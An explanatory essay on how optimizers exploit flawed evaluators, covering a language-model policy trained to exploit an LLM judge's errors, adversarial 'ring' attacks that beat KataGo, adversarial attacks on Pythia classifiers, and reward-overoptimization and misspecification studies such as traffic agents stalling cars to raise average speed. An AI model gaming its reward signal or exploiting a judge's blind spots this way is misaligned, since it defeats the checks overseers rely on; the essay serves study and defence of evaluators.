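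The policy was a small language model that almost never wrote such answers by itself (19 of 174,760 responses). It exploited nothing even when trained against the most vulnerable judge, so the researchers planted varying amounts of the patterns in its earlier training data, then trained it with a judge's verdict as the only reward.

The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, but the one the judge accepted most readily in only six. A judge's static accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. That judge's base model was only 93.3% accurate but accepted the worthless answers less often, and the policy exploited it in one run out of three.

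All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, so an undeserved reward has more effect when most honest attempts fail. A planner might likewise gain most from an evaluator's errors when good plans are hard to find.

The errors the policy can reach also change during training. In several runs, after one pattern had spread, a second that the judge accepted more readily became more common. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the winning pattern blocked, the policy exploited a different one, 10 or 20 steps later than before. They studied only one small policy over 300 training steps, and the patterns were already known. A larger policy may find others. The town's planner will choose the sedative only if its drafts include something like it, and a more inventive planner will draft more kinds of plan.

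## What do the defeats of superhuman Go programs show?

Computer programs evaluate positions in the board game Go much better than any human judge, and the game's rules settle whether an evaluation was right. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Computers have outplayed people since 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Researchers have since trained opponents to look for the programs' remaining errors.

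### How KataGo judges a position

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest Go program with publicly available code and networks. Its neural network takes a position, suggests promising moves, and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo learns to do both by playing against itself. After each game, training moves the estimated chance of winning closer to the actual result.

That estimate is a learned evaluator of positions on a board. Its false positives are lost positions that it scores as won.

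KataGo can also look ahead with a tree search before it moves. Each step of the search, called a visit, follows one possible line of play to a position it has not yet examined, runs the network on that position and uses the result to decide where to search next. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo's best network of 2022 played like a top-100 European player without any search. They judged it much stronger than the best human players when it used 4,096 visits per move.

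### An opponent that plays badly and wins

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves.

An adversary that loses every game learns little about what to change, so the researchers started theirs against an early version of KataGo that did no search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they replaced its opponent with a later version or let the opponent search more before each move. Even a half-formed trick could win some games against the weaker opponents, which gave the adversary feedback it could use to improve.

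The adversary first learned to win on a technicality, by leading KataGo to pass when passing ended the game and the computer rules gave the adversary more points. Training it took 20.4 days of computing on one graphics processor (GPU), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers fixed the flaw by hand, forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

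When the researchers repeated the training against the patched program, they got a very different adversary. It won all 1,048 of its games against the patched network playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched network at 4,096 visits per move, so the patch had not created the new weakness. Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, which the researchers put at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

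The adversary loses to amateurs and KataGo beats professionals, so KataGo would have beaten the adversary easily if only skill at Go mattered. The researchers were looking for a weak player that could beat KataGo, because they would have learned nothing about KataGo's errors from an adversary that had simply become better at Go. They also found that letting the adversary search more than 600 positions per move did not help it, so its strategy probably doesn't depend on looking far ahead.

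This result is a problem for the idea that developers can keep an evaluator safe by making it at least as strong as the optimizer. KataGo was much stronger than its opponent by any ordinary measure. Greater capability doesn't help an evaluator much if the optimizer can succeed by exploiting one thing the evaluator gets wrong.

### The ring

To win, the adversary first lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones join up in a large ring. It then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, KataGo's network gives it more than a 99% chance of winning, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

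More visits help less than one might expect because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network evaluates the ring wrongly now, it will probably still do so five moves later. The search detects the danger only when it goes deep enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

The ring itself seems to cause the error. In the online discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wu pointed out that KataGo consistently fails when there is a large ring but solves similar problems without one. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that were identical except for a single stone that completed the ring. The network's internal activity was much the same in both positions up to its 25th layer, but differed strongly in a few places in the 26th.

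Wu attributes this to how rarely rings arise when KataGo plays itself. Ordinary fights between groups are also very varied, but the network learns to judge them well because self-play produces so many of them. It gets too little practice with rings, and what it has learned about other fights doesn't carry over. The resulting error decides almost no games in self-play because it almost never comes up, but it decides most games against an opponent that builds a ring every time.

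The same weakness exists in other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it should not win any games against such programs. People were much better at transferring the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several more programs.

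In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he had spent months studying the program and started each game with a two-stone advantage, and that many experts had thought even one win would be a success. Afterwards he said he still could not be confident of beating it consistently with that advantage. Shin needed a head start to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, while Pelrine could give KataGo a head start because he knew about the ring. They played different versions of KataGo, so the matches are not a fair comparison of the two men.

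These results also count against the reply to Yudkowsky that a machine stupid enough to confuse smileys with happy people would fail in many other ways first. KataGo makes a mistake that amateurs can avoid, yet it is otherwise better than any human. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used it for about three years, and as far as the researchers know, no one had exploited the flaw. However, KataGo only plays Go, and a system with broad knowledge might have more ways to detect that something is wrong.

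### Three attempts at a repair

The adversary had beaten a program that nobody had designed to resist such attacks, so there was reason to hope that a deliberate repair would work. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They wanted a program that avoids mistakes a human would easily avoid and that can't be exploited with little compute. They trained new adversaries against each repaired program.

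Wu had already begun the simplest repair. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) started from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that a network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. But after about 1,150 more GPU-days of training against the repaired network, the adversary was winning 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using a ring attack.

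Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks. Against the one from December 2023, they found a "gift attack" that does not involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the capture, and the adversary uses the opportunity to save a group that would otherwise have died. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. More search largely defeats the attack, since the mistake is only two or three moves deep. Wu found that the network's outputs did not reflect the rule in these positions. His best guess is that the network was trained on many ordinary games with the same shape, where the rule almost never matters.

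The ring attack also worked again after further training. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. The researchers then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. Its rings were larger and more oblong than the original ones.

Training on a few hand-picked positions may have been too narrow, so the researchers tried iterated adversarial training, in which an attacker and a defender take turns learning. For nine rounds, they trained a KataGo network until it reliably beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it won again or used up its computing budget. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would not forget how to play normally.

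Each defender learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games with enough search, and could also beat all the earlier ones. Yet the ninth adversary beat the ninth defender in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. That adversary had been trained with 26% as much compute as the defender. All the adversaries in the series used rings, which differed in size, position and contents. The differences are subtle to a human player and don't make the attacks much harder to stop, but the network seems to have had to learn to handle each kind of ring separately.

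The researchers also trained an attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It used less than 5% of the final defender's training compute and beat that defender in 81% of games at 512 visits. *Iterated adversarial training*, a collection of the attacker's games, shows that it first leads KataGo to place pairs of stones with two empty points between them. This is an efficient, well-connected shape in normal play, but here the pairs later became part of a ring. Like the sedative plan, the attack exploits something that is usually a good sign.

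The remaining repair changed the design of the network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, one that fails on a long loop. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had never played it before, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a version trained further won 78% at 65,536 visits.

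Counting the original adversary's training, that last attack used 4.67 times as much computing as the transformer program's own training, which took only 563 GPU-days. Adapting the attack took about 409 GPU-days of extra training. The experiment shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, but the researchers acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might not have it.

A network that combines the two designs may do better. *ResTNet* (2024) tested one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and found that the original adversary succeeded against it much less often than the 70.44% average the paper reports for comparison. In the published version, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, the mixed network also played better, raising the win rate on the full-size board from 53.6% to 60.9%. So a change that made a program more capable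 also made it harder to fool. But beating the original adversary is a weak test, because Wu's repaired network also did so and then lost to an adversary trained against it.

### What the repairs achieved

The table compares the results for the ring attack, most from Tseng and colleagues and the earlier ones from Wang and colleagues. The last column gives all the computing that went into each attacker and each KataGo network.

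| KataGo network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search | Attacker's training compute, relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | 97% | 72% at 10,000,000 visits | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits | 26% |

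The 10% for the 2022 network replaces the earlier figure of 14%, because the later study estimated KataGo's own training cost to be higher.

All the repaired networks did better than the original at 4,096 visits, but they did not improve steadily. The May 2024 network had trained on ring positions for longer than the December 2023 one, yet it lost more often, even though its attacker had used less computing. This may be partly because the researchers trained the two attackers differently. Better attackers may exist, so the win rates are lower limits on how easily each network can be beaten.

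More search helped every network. It helped most against the attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds, whose win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096 and stopped improving. The original adversary had quickly gone from beating KataGo at low search to beating it at high search, so the nine rounds made that step harder. An evaluator may be much safer when it uses more computation for each judgment, at least after it has trained on attacks.

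The more robust network was also weaker in ordinary play. After nine rounds of training against adversaries, it lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network it had started from, with both at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of ordinary strength when they chose how many games to play against adversaries. They argue that there is no fundamental trade-off in Go between playing well and being hard to exploit, so better training might avoid the loss. But a developer who chose between these two networks by ordinary playing strength would pick the one that is easier to exploit.

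Most of KataGo's computing went into learning to play well, and only a small part into resisting attacks. Of the roughly 28,300 GPU-days behind the final defender, about 21,700 had gone into the 2022 network before the nine rounds began. The last column of the table therefore exaggerates the attacker's advantage if it is read as the computing used for attack divided by the computing used for defence. The researchers conclude that the offense-defense balance seems to favour attackers, but within the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

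Defending against a known attack therefore takes little effort, but the defender has to do this for many attacks, while the attacker needs only one that still works. Wu lists some of the ways rings can differ, such as their size, how solidly their stones connect and whether the group inside can survive, and the number of combinations is enormous. An attacker usually settles on one kind of ring that works and has no reason to look for others, so each round reveals only a small part of the defender's weaknesses.

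One of the FAR.AI essayists had asked his critic how many corrections an evaluator would need. In Go, the network generalized poorly from each correction, and nine rounds were not enough. Tseng and colleagues suggest either finding attacks much more efficiently, so that a defender can train on many more of them, or getting the network to learn more from each. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that enough adversarial training would eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit, because the attack on the May 2023 network had needed more computing for each gain in win rate. Nobody has shown how much training that would take.

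KataGo has continued to improve since these experiments. Its training website announced a large and very strong new network in April 2026. A few months later, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, described a new KataGo design based on transformers and reported that it misreads complicated fights less often. These networks may judge rings better too. No one seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against them, so the last good measurements are of the May 2024 network.

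### How much of this applies to other evaluators

In several ways, Go should be an easy place to build a robust evaluator. The program already plays far better than people, whereas today's judges of wellbeing have no comparable record. An adversary can make only legal moves, while a planner can write almost anything into a plan. The rules also provide a perfect standard for checking the evaluator. When KataGo trains on ring positions, it plays the game out and the result shows whether the network was right, so millions of corrections require only computing time, whereas the town would have to wait years for one.

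The defenders also knew what to look for. People can explain the ring attack to a novice in a few minutes, and amateurs can stop it almost every time. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended settings. That is a fair inference given KataGo's advantages, but Go programs may also have an unusual weakness. They learn by playing opponents just like themselves, which may leave whole types of position unexplored. A language model learns from text by many people with different interests, so it may have fewer such gaps, or have them in other places.

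The experiments also favoured the attacker because the researchers froze each KataGo network while the adversary played it as often as necessary, which put KataGo in the harder position that Goodfellow described. The town could update its evaluator while the planner works, but it would then need a reliable source of corrections.

Exploiting an error was also by far the easiest way for the adversary to beat KataGo, because winning by good play would have required becoming a better player than KataGo, which is extremely hard. A planner, by contrast, can also get high scores from an evaluator by producing plans that are really good. Beating KataGo is an extreme case of the hard problems on which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation, so the win rates are weak evidence of how often a planner would go wrong on an easy problem.

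On the other hand, a planner has less to do once it has found an error. The adversary had to steer a strong opponent into building a ring, move by move, and then win the game. The planner writes the whole plan itself and needs only a high score.

A language model can also follow written instructions, which KataGo cannot. Someone who notices that a judge overrates calm can add a sentence to its instructions, whereas Wu had to change the positions from which KataGo trained. An added instruction covers only an error that somebody has noticed, and the judge may not apply it to a new variation of that error.

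The Go experiments don't isolate the effect of making an evaluator more capable, because the KataGo networks differed in design, length of training and how many attacks they had seen. The results therefore don't show whether a larger network of the same kind would have been harder to beat. Wang and colleagues also tested their adversary on earlier stages of KataGo's training. It worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through but poorly against a much earlier one. An adversary that had learned to beat the earliest version likewise did poorly against the later two. Further training evidently removed some weaknesses and introduced others.

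## As classifiers grow, does attack or defence gain more?

The Go researchers attacked one KataGo network at a time, but developers will probably keep spending more on both their evaluators and the systems that optimize against them. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine how such growth affects wars and cyberattacks. They keep the ratio of the two sides' spending fixed while raising both budgets, and see whether attacks succeed more or less often. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

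A border wall illustrates the reason. Half a wall does little good because an attacker can go round it, so the second half is worth far more than the first. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but did not extend the line to cover Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost, and the German army came through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both France and Germany had spent twice as much.

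### A hundred flaws

Their model of software attacks carries over easily to evaluators. Suppose an evaluator has 100 flaws. The optimizer finds each one with probability x, and the developers, working independently and just as hard, find and repair each one with the same probability. The optimizer can exploit a flaw if it finds the flaw and the developers miss it, which happens with probability x(1 − x). The expected number of exploitable flaws is therefore

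100 · x(1 − x).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (x) | Expected exploitable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

When the developers and the optimizer both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so repairs do little to stop the optimizer. More searching by both sides then leaves the optimizer with more flaws to exploit, until each side finds half of all the flaws. After that, the developers have already repaired most of the flaws the optimizer finds, and further searching by both sides favours defence.

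For the town, the last column matters more than the middle one, because the planner needs only one flaw to get its sedative plan approved. The expected number of exploitable flaws starts to fall at x = 0.5, but the chance that at least one exists stays above 99% until x reaches about 0.95. To bring that chance down to 10%, the developers have to repair 999 of every 1,000 flaws. So defence does eventually win, but long after the expected number of flaws starts to fall.

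The developers can only get that far if there are few enough flaws to find them all. If the evaluator has a million flaws instead of 100, and each side finds a thousand, the optimizer has about 999 that the developers missed. If both sides double their effort, it has about 1,996. The repairs must also create few new flaws. If each repair introduces half a new flaw on average, the developers need 200 repairs to clear the original 100. If it introduces 0.9, they need 1,000, and at one or more they never finish. The failed repairs in Go look like a case with a very large number of flaws, since KataGo seems to have had to learn each kind of ring separately.

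Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defence as a case in which the defender may never catch up. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor hits nine times out of ten. If both sides fire ten, one missile gets through on average, and if both fire a thousand, a hundred get through. To gain the advantage, the ship would need enough interceptors in the air to block every path, but they would start to hit one another. An evaluator may be in the same position if every new kind of plan gives it another chance to make a mistake. Its developers would then face an error rate, like p in the earlier calculation with pN, rather than a list of flaws they could finish fixing.

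The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the defender, here the developers, does better when they overlap. If the town runs a copy of its planner against the evaluator before using the real one, it will tend to find and repair the flaws the real planner would have found. This works less well if the real planner is stronger than the copy or searches in a different way.

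Nobody knows how many flaws a real evaluator has, so developers cannot use the model to work out which side of the turning point they are on. They can measure how much more an attacker has to spend when the defender spends more, and how that amount changes as the evaluator grows.

### Larger language models under attack

In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues made these measurements on classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models that differ in size but share the same training data and procedure. They replaced each model's last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that chooses between two labels. The resulting classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. An expanded version of the paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, added models from the Qwen2.5 family.

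The classifiers had six tasks. Four were to separate spam from ordinary email, decide whether a film review was positive, check whether two passwords matched, and pick the longer of two words. The other two, which come closest to the work of a judge, were to compare two conversations and choose the one in which a chatbot was more helpful, or less harmful. These two were the hardest. On ordinary cases, no model reached 75% accuracy on either of them, while every model exceeded 85% on each of the other four.

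The attacker could add ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to a text without changing the correct answer. It chose them either at random or by using the classifier's gradients. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had been right about the original text and was wrong about the altered one, which separates robustness from accuracy on unaltered text.

Increasing the classifier's size alone helped a good deal on film reviews, where the guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. Size made no difference on the word-length task, and on spam the attack did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Even the good results depended on limiting the attacker to a few rounds of search, because with more rounds the attack succeeded almost every time.

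The attacker's own spending had a much steadier effect. If ρ is the attack's success rate and κ the amount of computing the attacker uses, the odds of success grew roughly as a power of κ:

ρ / (1 − ρ) ≈ c · κ^a.

The exponent a measures how quickly the odds of a successful attack rise as the attacker uses more resources. In a hypothetical example, an attack works 1% of the time, and the attacker then uses a hundred times the resources. If a = 1, the odds rise from 1:99 to 100:99, and the attack works about half the time. If a = 0.5, the odds rise only tenfold, and it works about 9% of the time. On most tasks, a was smaller for larger models, so extra resources helped the attacker less. But with another attack method on the spam task, a was larger for larger models in both families.

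### Training on the attacks

The researchers then tested adversarial training. In each round, they attacked 200 new texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary texts. The attacks became stronger each round because the classifiers soon learned to withstand weak ones.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. On spam, a fairly weak attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model after five rounds, and at most 1% of the time against the three largest. Adversarial training also took far less computing than making the models bigger. In one comparison, it reduced the success rate from 95% to 2% using less than 2% as much computing as the model's original training. Making the models bigger had helped most on film reviews, but even there the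 success rate fell only from 99% for small models to 15% for large ones. The adversarially trained classifiers stayed as accurate on ordinary texts or became more accurate, whereas the repaired KataGo network lost some of its ordinary strength.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to become robust, although each round took more computing. This fits the prediction, made in the sample-efficiency reply to Gleave and colleagues, that larger evaluators would need fewer corrections. Five rounds produce only 1,000 attacked texts. But adding tokens doesn't turn spam into ordinary mail, so the researchers already knew the right label for every attacked text, whereas the town would have to wait for its corrections.

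How well training against one attack protected against another depended on the attacks. Classifiers of all sizes that had trained against the guided attack also held up against a version that searched twice as long. When the researchers inserted the tokens at a different place in the text, the larger models kept improving as training went on, while some of the smallest stopped improving or got worse. Training against randomly chosen tokens gave little protection from the guided attack. Across two tasks, only one model brought the attack's success rate below 50%, and the smaller models gained more than the larger ones. The researchers suspect that small models learn a simple rule, such as treating odd endings as suspect, while large models need to see more sophisticated attacks before they learn anything useful.

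### The price of an attack

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues plotted the computing needed for an attack on a single text to succeed 5% of the time against the computing used for adversarial training. They divided both by the computing used for the model's original training, which removes the effect of larger models taking more computing to attack simply because they take more to run.

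Both axes are logarithmic, so a slope of 1 means that when the defender spends ten times as much, the attacker must also spend ten times as much to keep its success rate. The paper describes the slopes but doesn't give their values, so the figures below are only examples of what different slopes would mean.

| Slope | Rise in the attacker's cost when the defender spends 10 times as much | When the defender spends 1,000 times as much |
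|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | 126 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 3,981 times |

With a slope of 0.7, a defender who doubles its spending raises the attacker's cost by only 62%. The attack still gets more expensive, so a defender could eventually make it unaffordable for an attacker with a fixed budget. But if both budgets grow at the same rate, each increase leaves the attacker better off.

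In the 2024 version, the slope for film reviews was below 1. For spam, it was close to 1 for smaller models and possibly lower for larger ones. The 2025 version concludes that, at every size studied, doubling the adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. It also finds that adversarial training becomes more effective on larger models, so defenders might gain the advantage if models grow enough.

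These two findings are consistent because a line on the plot has a height as well as a slope. Larger models gained more from their first round of adversarial training, so their lines started higher. Suppose the slope is 0.7 and a larger model initially takes ten times as much compute to attack. Each tenfold increase in both sides' compute then about halves that advantage, so both would have to grow about 2,000 times to erase it. A developer could also renew the advantage by continuing to enlarge the model. Expecting this to work far beyond 11.6 billion parameters is extrapolation, and on spam the slope may get worse with size.

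In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the early results, Gleave (2024) said that, in absolute terms, a defender still has to use orders of magnitude more compute than an attacker. He said at the time that doubling the training doubled the compute needed for an attack, which was slightly more favourable to defence than the slopes the paper later reported. He also expected the greater value of larger models to cancel their advantage, since people will spend more to exploit them.

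That comparison is between the effort of protecting a classifier on all texts and the effort of fooling it on one. A spammer who has to work out a new attack for every email must repeat that effort a million times to send a million emails, so a defence can be worthwhile even if it takes much more effort than a single attack. The town lacks this advantage because its planner can put all its effort into one plan. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, twenty different drafts will on average include one that gets through.

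Howe and colleagues expect their results to extend to reward models, which return a score instead of a label, but they didn't test any. Their attacker was a fixed search procedure given varying amounts of compute, so the experiments provide little evidence about a more intelligent attacker. Studies of AI oversight directly vary the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees.

The attacks were also strings of mostly meaningless tokens, which a person would notice at once. Gleave guessed that enough adversarial training could eliminate attacks of this kind. He worried more about attacks that resemble persuasion, because a more capable model learns more of the accidental patterns in its training data, and these attacks can exploit them. The link between calm and a good life in the town's evaluator is one such pattern. If he is right, a larger evaluator could become harder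 to fool with gibberish but easier to fool with a well-written plan, and an experiment that used only gibberish would miss the second effect.

### What happened with images

Earlier research on image classifiers found that increasing model size improves robustness, but slowly. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained models of many sizes and found that robustness did not grow in proportion to size. They urged researchers to stop relying on more computing power.

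In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tried to work out where the trend was heading. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and lorries. The attacker could change every pixel slightly, by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Classifiers identified nearly all of the original photographs, but the best one identified only about 71% after an attack.

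Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificially generated images and fitted a formula to the results. With perfectly realistic training images, it reads

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the network's loss (its average error under a mixture of ordinary and attacked images), N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows, but E stays however large both become. The fitted value of E put the ceiling at about 90% accuracy under attack. The formula also showed that earlier researchers had made their networks too large and trained them on too few images. By correcting this and spending more, the team raised the record to 73.71%.

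They estimate that reaching 90% would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. The record network had needed a little over 10^21. The estimate is fragile because it extrapolates so far beyond the data, and it holds only for networks and training methods like theirs. They showed how much better design and training can change when, with the same training compute, they beat the previous record by almost a percentage point using a network less than a third the size.

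The ceiling turned out to come from attacks that changed what some photographs showed. Three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 attacked photographs that had fooled their best network, and they could not do so reliably either. Together with GPT-4, they judged that 727 of these photographs no longer showed the original object. Some had become unrecognizable, and others clearly showed something else, such as a horse that now looked like a different animal. Assuming people would have recognized every photograph the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. Excluding the 727 photographs raises the figure for people to 96.46% and the network's to 79.49%.

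Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attacks weren't designed to fool them. But the result is a reason to be careful when interpreting any ceiling on robustness, because some of the network's apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. A picture could still be labelled a horse after the attack had turned it into something else. A network that reached 90% would have been about as good as a person, even though the benchmark would have marked a tenth of its answers wrong.

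The record has mattered less since then, as attention has moved to models that handle language or both language and images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains from letting a model use more computing for each answer, but only if training has prepared the model to apply its security instructions to attacked inputs. Most of the models it tested were small.

### Why smoothness takes parameters

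*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect that larger models can be more robust. Its theorem concerns a model's smoothness, measured by the Lipschitz constant K. Changing the input by a distance δ changes the output by at most Kδ. An attacker who wants to raise the score by 10 points must therefore change the input by at least 10/K, so a smaller K forces larger and more visible changes.

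Take n training examples, each described by d numbers, with some random noise in their labels. Bubeck and Sellke proved, under technical conditions on the data and the model, that any model with p parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise allows must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

√(nd / p).

A model needs only about n parameters to fit n labels, but about nd to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of values in each input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A model with 50,000 parameters could fit the labels, but the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant would be about 55. With 15 million parameters the bound drops to about 3, and with 154 million to 1. A network that seems far too large for its task may therefore be no larger than it needs to be to fit the data smoothly.

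The theorem shows only that small models must fail. A large model can be smooth, but training may not make it so, and the image classifiers that are easiest to fool often have many parameters. The theorem also applies only to models that fit the noise in the labels, which a model trained on each example only once usually doesn't do. Where the theorem does apply, adding parameters improves the bound only if the training set grows more slowly than the model. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the most efficient way to increase robustness was to enlarge the network and the training set at about the same rate, which would leave nd/p roughly unchanged.

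Smoothness also only protects against small changes. It would stop the town's planner from gaining 20 points by changing one word in a decent plan's description. But a plan that sedates every resident differs from a decent one in many ways, so even a very smooth evaluator could give it a score of 97.

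## Does a larger judge hold out longer when a model is trained against it?

Howe and colleagues attacked their classifiers with a fixed search procedure, one text at a time. A policy in training is more adaptable, because it changes after every batch of scores and keeps whatever raised them. Gao and colleagues measured how long judges of different sizes last against such a policy, and later experiments build on their curves.

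### The 2022 curves

The gold-standard model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained each judge on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then used two methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, to optimize a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each judge. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the policy so that answers with high scores become more likely.

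They measured how far each method had moved the policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. The gold-standard score R starts at 0 and closely follows one of two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the policy gains by following the judge, and β how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain. In best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had searched through only 1,000 answers at most, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

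Larger judges had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the judge's size, so the whole benefit of size came through β, and it can be large. If α = 2 and β = 1, the gold-standard score peaks at 2.7, when d is also 2.7. If a larger judge halves β, the score peaks at 10, when d is about 20. In the experiments d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so with the larger judge the score would peak after about seven times as many steps. But the score still falls eventually if β is above zero.

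Penalizing the policy for its KL divergence did not help. It had about the same effect on the gold-standard score as stopping training early.

One test question was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a judge with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Out of a hundred, its top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the gold-standard model scored much lower than the sponge. Out of 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole. The gold-standard model was wrong here too, scoring that answer slightly higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are much noisier than the averages behind the curves.

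### When the policy grows

Developers will enlarge the policy as well as the judge, so Gao and colleagues compared a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, first against a small judge and then against a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy gave better answers from the start and gained less from training. But by this measure it was no more prone to exploit the judge's errors, since its gold-standard score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point and the judge overrated its answers by almost the same amount.

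They tried only these two sizes. They thought neither policy was capable enough to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that are.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, reported that more capable optimizers often did more harm. They wrote nine faulty rewards, each slightly different from the true objective, for four simulations (road traffic, an epidemic, a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and a video game). Then they trained agents of very different sizes on each reward.

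In the traffic simulation, an agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The true objective is to keep journeys short, but the agent is rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Small agents merge their cars onto the highway, which slows the other traffic a little. Agents above a certain size keep their cars stopped on the ramp. This raises the average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp and no longer have to slow down, but the cars on the ramp never finish their journeys.

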